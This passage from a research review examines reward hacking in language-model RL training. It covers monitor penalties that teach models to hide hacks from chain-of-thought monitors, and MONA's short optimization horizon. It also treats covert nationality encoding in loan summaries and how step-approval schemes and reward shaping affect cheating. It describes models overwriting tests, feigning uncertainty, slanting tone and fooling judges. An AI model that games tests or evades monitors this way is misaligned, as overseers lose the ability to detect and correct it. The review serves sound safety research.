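The Qwen3 study answers part of his objection, because it also tested a penalty on the summary alone. In those runs, the models stopped mentioning the leaked information in their chain of thought, even though the penalty didn't apply there. This happened both on held-out tasks and on the medical questions, so the effect isn't confined to one task. In one medical example, the model's reasoning feigned uncertainty about basic first aid for burns before it chose the user's preferred treatment, essential oils. The hacks were still easy, though, and the plots again show the clearest of four runs. The summary penalty was also stricter than the penalty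 on the reasoning, so the study can't show which causes more hiding.

Both projects penalized models for admitting to cheating but still rewarded the cheating itself. Penalizing the cheating directly gives a model an incentive not to cheat, if the monitor can see the cheating in the output.

### Penalties that reduced cheating

Several experiments of that kind had better results. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the test-overwriting loophole that Wong and colleagues later used. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of attempts. Without any intervention, the model learned the hack in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

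The researchers gave the monitor's flags two uses. They either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, or dropped the flagged attempts from training. Each setup had three seeds:

| Monitor | Penalty | Dropping flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe reading the model's activations | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
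| Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the code | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

With perfect labels, the models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still gave good protection because it caught 85–95% of the hacks. It also raised many false alarms, so the models learned less about programming.

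The probe's success is surprising because the penalty only equaled the reward for passing, so a hack that the monitor sometimes misses can still earn more on average than an honest failure. One run with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time failed this way. A few undetected hacks around step 50 raised the average reward for hacking enough for training to reinforce it.

The probe penalty may have worked because it acted before the hack became common. Each run with the penalty had at most three successful hacks in roughly 51,000 attempts, so training had almost no undetected hacks to reinforce. This fits the earlier argument about exploration.

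Three seeds are few for results this variable. Only one penalty run exceeded 20% hacking, and it used the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, not the one with 70%. This is more likely due to chance than to a benefit from worse monitoring. The runs that learned to hack also showed signs of evasion. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points in these runs, and *Steering RL Training* describes longer responses and misleading code comments in some of them.

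*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) adds a medical task in which the model earns part of the reward for agreeing with the patient. Models trained with its best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant rise in hacking.

In the larger study by Wong and colleagues, with ten seeds and up to twice as many training steps, most coding runs still learned to hack under a standard penalty from either a probe or a language-model judge. The probes may account for much of the difference between this result and the 2025 benchmark's. The benchmark's probe was trained on examples from the same set of programming problems, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other datasets. When they trained a probe on hacks from the same environment, it did suppress hacking.

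They then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the threshold for a flag, mixed in easier problems and used a stronger judge. With probes, they dropped flagged attempts instead of penalizing them. The changes in hacking are in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor:

| Task | Monitor | Standard penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
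| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Inventing facts in biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Inventing facts in biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The improved judge also eliminated hacking in biographies. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the facts the model invented during training, compared with 68% on the probe's own training data. An earlier abstract of the paper claimed that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the November 2026 version claims only that some interventions returned it to its level before training.

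A stronger judge doesn't remove the risk of evasion. When a judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three coding runs, Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges not used in training and found that their accuracy had also fallen, by 30% to 34%. The model had apparently learned tricks that work on language models in general, so a developer can't assume that a new judge will catch what the training judge misses.

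These results are good evidence that penalties can reduce cheating when the monitor sees the cheating itself. They don't contradict OpenAI's finding about reasoning, because Qwen3-4B wrote no chain of thought in either study that the penalties could have made uninformative. Wong and colleagues do disagree with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) about the activation shifts described earlier. That paper trained models against deception probes in a coding environment where hardcoding the tests arises naturally. Wong and colleagues describe their results as a mixture of honesty and obfuscation, and they found, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause such shifts.

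The most direct contrary result comes from Anwar and colleagues, who kept the penalty on flagged reasoning but added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the answer. Their training algorithm samples 16 attempts at each problem. The added reward for attempt i is based on

log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log (average of π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) over all 16 reasonings zₖ)

The score is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and 0.05 on average, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the model would give the same answer whatever it had written, the score is 0. A model that reasons normally and then hacks regardless of that reasoning therefore gets little reward from this term.

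When the reward included both terms, the Python model unlearned its hacking and the math model never began to hack, while the monitor's accuracy stayed high. In Lean, hacking fell but did not disappear. The averages again come from three seeds. So penalizing reasoning does not have to make a model hide its hacking if another part of the reward gives uninformative reasoning a lower score.

A model might game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B on science questions and told it what the evaluator rewarded. The share of reasoning traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55% when the prompt said that predictable answers earn more, and to 26% when it explained the formula. Another model judged only about 1% of the attempts to be deliberate gaming. Reasoning can also predict an answer well without showing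 that the answer is a hack, so the added reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals what a monitor is looking for.

### When the model barely cheats

Before crediting a penalty with preventing cheating, researchers need to know how much the model would have cheated without one. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, shows how much this varies between models. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some as simple as adding a certain comment to the code, and tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were real attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

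EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to hack, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally capable, each finding about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

If a study of a Qwen model reports little cheating under a penalty, the penalty may therefore have done less to prevent cheating than it seems. The 2025 benchmark avoids this problem because its model learned to hack in every run without a penalty. That model was a smaller Qwen3 than EleutherAI used, so whether a model learns to hack must depend on the loophole as well as the model. The benchmark's prompt named the function to overwrite, and one simple trick worked on every problem. EleutherAI's models had to work out different exploits from hints disguised as specifications, logs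 or error messages.

The same problem affects the studies that did find hiding. To get enough cheating to study, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned their model on hacks or hinted at the loophole, and Mitrani and colleagues directly rewarded their model for using leaked answers. These models therefore had far more practice at cheating than a small model ordinarily gets, and more chances to learn to cheat without mentioning it. A frontier model may not need this help, since the one OpenAI monitored found its exploits during ordinary training.

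## Does shortening the optimization horizon remove the incentive to hide?

A model has an incentive to leave a hack out of its reasoning only because the hack earns reward later and training passes that reward back to the earlier text. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) stops the reward from passing back by reinforcing each step only for its own reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed it, claim that MONA can prevent some hacks even if the overseer could never have detected them.

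### What training counts at each step

A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning counts the step's own reward, rᵢ, and the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA maximizes only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the step approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A coding model can still learn to write a function that it will need ten steps later, as long as the overseer can see why the function would help.

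MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. For example, disabling an alarm earns no reward by itself, and a theft fails while the alarm is on. Ordinary training reinforces disabling the alarm because it lets the later theft succeed. Under MONA, the only reward for disabling the alarm is the overseer's rating of that step.

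Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about a diagram in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. An action has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that the objective counts. Under ordinary training, every later state and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, the paths reach only the step's immediate result, reward and approval. Training with MONA therefore gives the model no reason to use one step to prepare a hack for a later one.

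The theorem covers what training rewards and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. A model may keep a habit of hacking from earlier training, or take a step that looks good to the overseer and happens to make a hack possible. It also still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

### The loan experiment

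Farquhar and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to get information past a monitor, and whether MONA would prevent it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, summarized invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one after reading only its summary. The monitor, a frozen copy of the same model, rated each summary from 0 to 10 for references to the applicant's nationality, and the model lost 0.1 reward per point. The monitor saw everything the model wrote, so the model could not write out a plan without the monitor seeing it.

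The researchers built the data so that covertly passing nationality along would increase the reward. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of those labels at random, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore matched the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality always matched it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

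These figures show what each kind of summary could earn if the model then made the best decision the summary allowed, with no discount on later rewards:

| Summary | Monitor penalty | Average decision reward | What ordinary training counts for the summary | What MONA counts for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States nationality, with the maximum penalty | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
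| Signals nationality without alerting the monitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training favors summaries that carry the covert signal. MONA gives them the same reward as neutral summaries, so the model gains nothing by learning to send the signal. In the second step, the decision reward still trains the model to judge the summary it is given.

The results over five seeds matched this analysis. Both methods kept the average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. The model trained with MONA scored close to the limit of 0.4, and the ordinary one scored well above it, which it could do only by using nationality. Both models received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also trained the summary.

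To confirm the explanation, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. A model that relied entirely on nationality would get every decision wrong, and its average score would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. This test can expose a signal that no reader has spotted in the text, but the developer must already suspect the right attribute and be able to change it without changing the correct answer.

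The signal was in the tone of the summaries. For a teacher earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application listed her as Welsh, but stressed how little disposable income she had when it listed her as English. Elsewhere the model made English applicants look risky by emphasizing information missing from the form, such as their credit history. Each summary seems reasonable by itself, and a reader can see the bias only by comparing the Welsh and English versions.

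Any reader can also pick up on tone, so the hack may not really have taken two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and comparing its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the summaries were slanted enough to sway whoever read them. Later the gap widened, partly because the untrained copy did worse. By then the summaries and decisions had adapted to each other, making the hack a multi-step one.

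### Did the penalty cause the encoding?

The obvious explanation is that the model learned to hide nationality because the monitor penalized it for mentioning it. Farquhar gives this explanation in *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the work. He argues that if the forbidden behavior helps with the later task, a model trained against a monitor may well find a way to continue the behavior undetected.

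A mistake in one experiment casts doubt on this explanation. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. If the bonus mirrored the penalty, stating nationality openly could have received a total reward of up to 2, twice as much as signaling it covertly. The ordinary model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone of the summary.

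Farquhar and colleagues think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before the experiment, and they suspect that ordinary safety training had taught it not to display bias openly. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model produces, and this model almost never mentioned nationality openly. It did vary its tone, and the variations that led to correct decisions earned more reward. The monitor was almost never triggered, so its score had little effect either way.

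In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open chat model, without a monitor. They trained it to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one, and the reward depended only on the recommendation and its format. The model wrote its reasoning and its recommendation in a single response. After training, about 99.5% of its recommendations on new applications followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while restating the application.

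The model's reasoning was still biased. It called a yearly shortfall of $1,090 a minor concern for one Canadian applicant and a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. Arditi and colleagues then took responses that didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, and swapped the nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its own biased reasoning. When they let the model add to the fixed reasoning, 75% stayed the same.

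Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on age, education and occupation, which a loan officer could mention without embarrassment, and the model still cited most of them only occasionally. This weakens the idea that safety training is the whole explanation. How the model had reasoned before training mattered more. Training made the model cite an attribute more often if citing it had tended to go with correct answers, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. The work is preliminary, covers one model, and relies on another language model to judge whether an attribute served as a reason.

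So the loan experiment is weak evidence that penalties cause hiding. The MONA paper's conclusion that current systems can learn "to encode reasoning to defeat monitors" is stronger than the reversed run supports, because the model wrote in much the same way when the monitor rewarded candor. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence, because its baseline model described its hacks openly. A penalty can evidently make an open model hide its hacks, but a model that was never inclined to disclose them will leave them out even without a penalty.

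If anything, the accident makes MONA look more useful. In both versions of the loan task, the covert signal persisted because summaries containing it earned reward when the decisions were correct. Dropping the penalty would have left that reward in place, but MONA removes it regardless of why the model avoided mentioning nationality.

### Approval that looks at the outcome

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a step without seeing how it turned out, and a developer could easily undo this while trying to improve the approval. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its own later step, but it could still influence the frozen model. It soon learned to slant its summaries so that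 the frozen model accepted Welsh applicants and rejected English ones, and the label-swapping test again showed that nationality was driving the decisions. The optimization horizon was still one step, but the approval for that step now included the future reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What this permits or prevents |
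|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the model continues | Allows plans the overseer can follow but not produce |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task itself in a simulator | The model can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
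| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the model finish the real task | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments correspond to the second row and the frozen decision-maker to the fourth. The prediction market is the most surprising entry, since nobody in it observes the real outcome. Traders who noticed the slant in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Relying on an accurate forecast of the reward can therefore be as dangerous as using the reward itself. The overseer has to forecast whether the step helps with the task as intended, and base the approval on reasons it understands. A popular shortcut is to approve a step because many trial runs from it succeed, but this doesn't meet that requirement either.

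### What happens between one step and the whole task

A developer doesn't have to choose between one step and the full task. With a horizon of three steps, for example, training could maximize

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + approval of what follows

so that the model learns from results over a short stretch and from the overseer's forecast beyond it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested such horizons in Camera Dropbox, a toy world on a 16-square grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. For approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that behaves as intended would do from each position, and in some runs they added random noise to imitate a worse overseer.

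With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon lengthened, blocking the camera became more common. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and with a very short one it often couldn't do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. When the researchers changed the setup so that blocking the camera took more moves, the horizon could be longer before the agent began to do it.

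Accurate approval nearly specifies the right behavior in this world, so an agent that follows it should be expected to behave well. The hack's return at long horizons, even though the approval stayed accurate, is more informative. In another run, MONA trained an agent that always hacked to stop, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

A developer of a real system would not know how many steps the most dangerous hack takes, so they could not use such a chart to choose a safe horizon. A shorter horizon also does not always mean less reward or less hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. An agent might also take the first steps of a long hack because they earn reward soon, and then be close enough to the end to complete the hack within its horizon. When the horizon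 is longer than one step, later rewards also shape how the agent will act in the next few steps, which indirectly changes which actions earn reward now. The researchers expect this effect to be milder than that of full-length optimization but find it hard to predict.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) partially checks these results by recalculating figures from data that DeepMind had released from training with neural networks. The data show hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the training, so the figures confirm the reported contrast but don't independently replicate it.

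The new part of Heath's study replaces ideal approval with learned approval. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to an intended attempt, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run had no hacking, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to hack. Most settings also had only one run. Moreover, a classifier that recognizes hacks requires someone to have already identified the hack, while MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody has.

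### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

In another of DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. However, MONA does nothing to prevent a hack that fits within one step.

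MONA prevented this hack because the easy tests increased the reward only in the second step. But within that step, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think hacks within a single step are usually easier to detect, and they advise developers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately. This practical argument weakens as each step includes more work, because a model that writes 10,000 lines of code in one step has plenty of room for a hack.

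The test-writing experiment also shows how misleading the training reward can be. Over ten seeds, the MONA models earned less of the reward that training measured but did better on good-quality tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who compared only the training rewards would have chosen the models that cheated. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it would have something to learn, and a penalty for long code made the trivial solution more attractive. The size of the difference may not carry over to other settings.)

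An agent trained with MONA will normally get less of the measured reward, since it isn't trained to maximize the total. When that reward is trustworthy, getting less of it means the agent does the task less well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

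How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. The paper proves that if approval equals the future reward an optimal player would collect, MONA learns an optimal strategy. If approval reflects the future reward some expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as that expert. A model can therefore outperform the expert whose judgment trains it by choosing, at each step, the action that would lead to the most reward if the expert took over afterward. It has no reason to learn a plan whose advantage the overseer can't see.

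In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm from undetected hacks was still limited and people could usually fix hacks once they found them. They made an exception for a developer who cannot tolerate even rare disguised violations of some safety property and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to spread.

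### Would MONA have prevented OpenAI's result?

Nobody appears to have tried MONA on OpenAI's task, and the answer turns on what counts as a step. The model reasoned, opened files and edited them many times, and Baker and colleagues gave one reward for the whole attempt. A developer could divide such an attempt in several ways:

| Division into steps | What passing the tests would reinforce | Effect on the test-editing hack |
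|---|---|---|
| The whole attempt is one step | All the reasoning and all the edits | None, since this is the training OpenAI used |
| Each file view or edit is a step, and the tests run after the last edit | The last edit and the reasoning just before it | Partial, since the model could edit the test last |
| As above, but submitting the work is a separate step | Only the decision to submit | Removes the test reward for the hack, so approval decides |

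The attempt has many steps under the earlier definition, because the model sees a file's contents before it decides what to do next. But replacing one line of a test file takes only one action. If the tests run immediately afterward, the edit and its payoff fall within the same step, and MONA does not change the incentive to hide.

If submission were a separate step, the reward for editing a test would depend only on the overseer's judgment of the edit. An overseer who saw the edit would surely object to a deleted check. The model would then gain nothing by leaving the edit out of its reasoning, because the reward for passing the tests would no longer reinforce that reasoning. However, showing the edits to OpenAI's monitor would probably have removed most of the problem without MONA. An overseer who saw only the reasoning, as OpenAI's monitor did, might approve a harmless-sounding step that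 contained the edit, and training would reinforce that step.

Under the third division, the model also could no longer learn from test results which edits fix the program, so nearly all of its progress in coding would depend on the overseer's ability to recognize a good edit in advance. A horizon of a few steps would restore some of that learning, but it would also restore the reward for editing the tests shortly before they run.

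MONA seems better suited to preventing laborious hacks, like the fake pandas library and stub files from OpenAI's frontier run. If the model spreads such work over many steps, ordinary training credits each step when the tests pass. Under MONA, each stub would need approval from an overseer who couldn't foresee that it would help pass the tests. The overseer could reject the stubs simply for lack of a good reason to write them, without recognizing them as part of a hack.

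MONA removes the reward for hiding a plan whose benefits come later, but if the overseer scores the reasoning, training still rewards reasoning that makes the current step look good to the overseer. An overseer who reads a persuasive explanation before giving approval may rate a bad step highly, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the model explain itself can make single-step hacks more likely.

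## Which mixtures of step approval and outcome reward invite hiding?

OpenAI's monitor could only flag an attempt or let it pass. An overseer who gives step approval can object to a hack in degrees, and the effect of the objection depends on how the developer combines it with the outcome reward. The simplest mixed reward is a weighted average:

R = (1 − w) × outcome + w × approval

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the overseer has no influence, and at 1 the tests have none.

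### How strongly must the overseer object?

Suppose, as before, that a hidden hack passes the tests 90% of the time and honest work passes 20% of the time, so their average outcome rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. Approval also runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the steps, and the hack's approval is lower than honest work's by δ. The hack gains 0.7(1 − w) from the outcome and loses wδ in approval. Training therefore favors the hack whenever

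δ < 0.7(1 − w)/w

Too much weight on approval creates a different problem, because training can then favor work that looks good to the overseer but never passes the tests. Such work gives up an average outcome reward of 0.2, but it earns more total reward than honest work once its approval is higher by more than 0.2(1 − w)/w.

| Weight on approval, w | The hidden hack wins if its approval is lower by less than | Useless work wins if its approval is higher by more than |
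|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Approval scores can't differ by more than 1. At weights below about 0.41, the hack therefore wins even if the overseer gives it 0 and gives honest work 1. At a weight of 0.9, an objection of 0.08 is enough to stop the hack, but a model can also profit from impressing the overseer by as little as 0.02. (This is the same trade-off as in the earlier penalty calculation, where a weight of 0.9 corresponds to a λ of 9.)

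The gap δ can shrink during training, as a monitor's recall can. The developer therefore needs to know δ for the best-disguised hack the model can find, which is hard to measure in advance. If the overseer rates that hack above honest work, the hack earns more total reward whatever the weight on step approval.

At w = 1, passing the tests earns no reward, so the hack loses its advantage of 0.7. The model still has an incentive to get the overseer's approval, as under MONA. It can do that by doing better work or by making poor work look good, for instance with a confident explanation of an edit that fixes nothing.

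The developer also has to combine many step scores into one number. Suppose a hack needs one bad edit in an attempt of 20 steps, and the overseer gives that edit 0 and every other step 1. The average falls by only 0.05, so at w = 0.9 the hack still earns more reward than honest work, even though the overseer recognized it. If the developer adds the scores instead, the model can make up for the bad edit with one extra harmless step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step scores is a primary cause of hacking against learned judges of steps, and that using the lowest score instead substantially reduces it. Here, the lowest score would make δ equal to 1. But this rule can also penalize honest attempts. If the overseer wrongly rejects 3% of good steps, about 46% of honest 20-step attempts contain at least one rejected step.

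Instead of averaging the two rewards, a developer can multiply them, as OpenAI did, or reward approval only when the attempt succeeds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a conditional scheme for code generation, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code. This prevents a model from being rewarded for polished reasoning that fails, but a hack that passes the tests is also eligible for the approval reward. For example, a passing attempt might receive 1 plus an approval score from 0 to 1, and a failing attempt 0. If honest work passes 20% of the time and the hack passes 90%, honest work averages at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the hack averages at least 0.9 even with an approval score of 0.

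### Approval that cancels out over the whole task

Some kinds of step approval can't remove an outcome hack, even when the overseer sees the hack and objects to every step. This follows from a result about reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to guide a model whose first reward would otherwise come late.

Shaping can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recounts the case of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for moving closer and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one form of shaping avoids such problems. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising each situation s looks, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

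γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Adding this to the original reward leaves the best full-horizon strategy unchanged.

With γ = 1, the reason is simple arithmetic. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

All the intermediate scores cancel. The starting score Φ₀ is the same for every strategy, and in tasks that end, the final score is set to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same total to every strategy's reward.

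An overseer who rates each step by how much better or worse the work looks afterward gives approval of nearly this form. Suppose the work starts with a score of 0.5. Two honest edits would raise it to 0.7 and then 0.9, while two edits that set up a hack would instead lower it to 0.3 and then 0.1. Submitting the work ends the task and resets the score to zero.

| | First edit | Second edit | Submission | Total approval | Average outcome | Total reward |
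|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Hack | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The hack is still ahead of honest work by 0.7, exactly as it would be without an overseer, because submission removes the approval that honest work gained and deducts less from the hack.

A wiser overseer wouldn't help, because the result holds for any potential. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential can be incorrect and can even change during training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that shaping changes the value of every strategy by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves their ranking, so a hack that beats honest work will still beat it, even if a third strategy beats both.

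In practice, training doesn't always find the best strategy, and shaping affects how quickly a model learns, so shaping might lead a model to honest solutions before it discovers the hack. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, rewards a tool call by how much it improves the correctness of a trial answer. The paper describes this as potential-based shaping but calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the trial answer only approximates the value of a situation and the training algorithm rescales rewards across whole attempts. TACO would also reward a tool call that found a leaked answer, because the trial answer would improve.

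The scores don't fully cancel if the developer doesn't reset the final one. Honest work then totals 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6 and the hack totals 0.9 + (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so honest work earns more. But the intermediate scores still cancel, so the hack earns less only because the overseer dislikes the finished work. It would earn more than honest work if the model could make the finished work look good.

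Shortening the optimization horizon has a larger effect. If only the current step's reward counts, the first honest edit earns 0.2 and the first edit of the hack loses 0.2, and no later reward reverses this. The approval scores, which changed nothing over the full task, now determine what the model learns. The developer would have to drop the deduction at submission, or the model would learn to keep making harmless edits and never submit. Farquhar and colleagues call MONA's approval a kind of reward shaping, and MONA's effect comes from combining that approval with the short horizon.

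A monitor penalty isn't potential-based, because nothing later in the attempt cancels it. It changes the best strategy to the one that earns the most outcome reward after subtracting the expected penalty. If a hack can avoid flags, the new best strategy is an unflagged hack. Ordinary step bonuses aren't guaranteed to preserve the best strategy either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer attempts or delay finishing, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best.

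So a developer who wants approval to deter hacks has to give up the guarantee that approval does no harm.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

The weighted average shows how large an objection must be, but not why some rewards on reasoning make the reasoning less informative and others don't. In the post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to predict this before training. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output and shapes the computation that produces it, and a CoT reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning and shapes that text. They ask whether an accurate description of the computation could also earn a high CoT reward.

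| Relation | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text with a high CoT reward makes the model do computations that improve its output reward | Rewarding sound steps in a derivation | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns a high CoT reward and accurately describes the computation | Rewarding reasoning in capital letters | None |
| In conflict | Text with a high CoT reward can't describe the computation that the output reward needs | Penalizing talk of hacking when hacking passes the tests | Falls |

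A model can earn more reward by hiding its plan to hack the tests if a monitor penalizes reasoning that states the plan but the hack itself is still rewarded. Rewarding the model for writing in capital letters doesn't create this incentive, because it can state the same plan in capitals.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks. In one, they monitored for reasoning about planting a backdoor in code, and in the other, a model tracked a series of coin flips. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts to rewards shown in its prompt without changing its weights. Monitorability collapsed under rewards classed as in conflict and stayed high under the others. For aligned rewards, the post reports only that monitorability stayed high, which is weaker than the predicted improvement. The text gives no figures for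 any of these results.

One of the in-conflict rewards was a penalty for long reasoning, which had nothing to do with misbehavior. On the coin task, it pushed the model toward abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what the model was reasoning about. Developers have ordinary reasons to want shorter reasoning, such as cost, so they could make the reasoning harder to monitor without using an overseer.

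In-conflict rewards were also much harder for models to optimize than the other kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, and think it may explain why some earlier experiments found no hiding despite an incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes signaled their price limits through the size of an opening bid, which earned them more, but they settled on bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, but it still shows that a model won't necessarily learn covert signaling when it has an incentive to.

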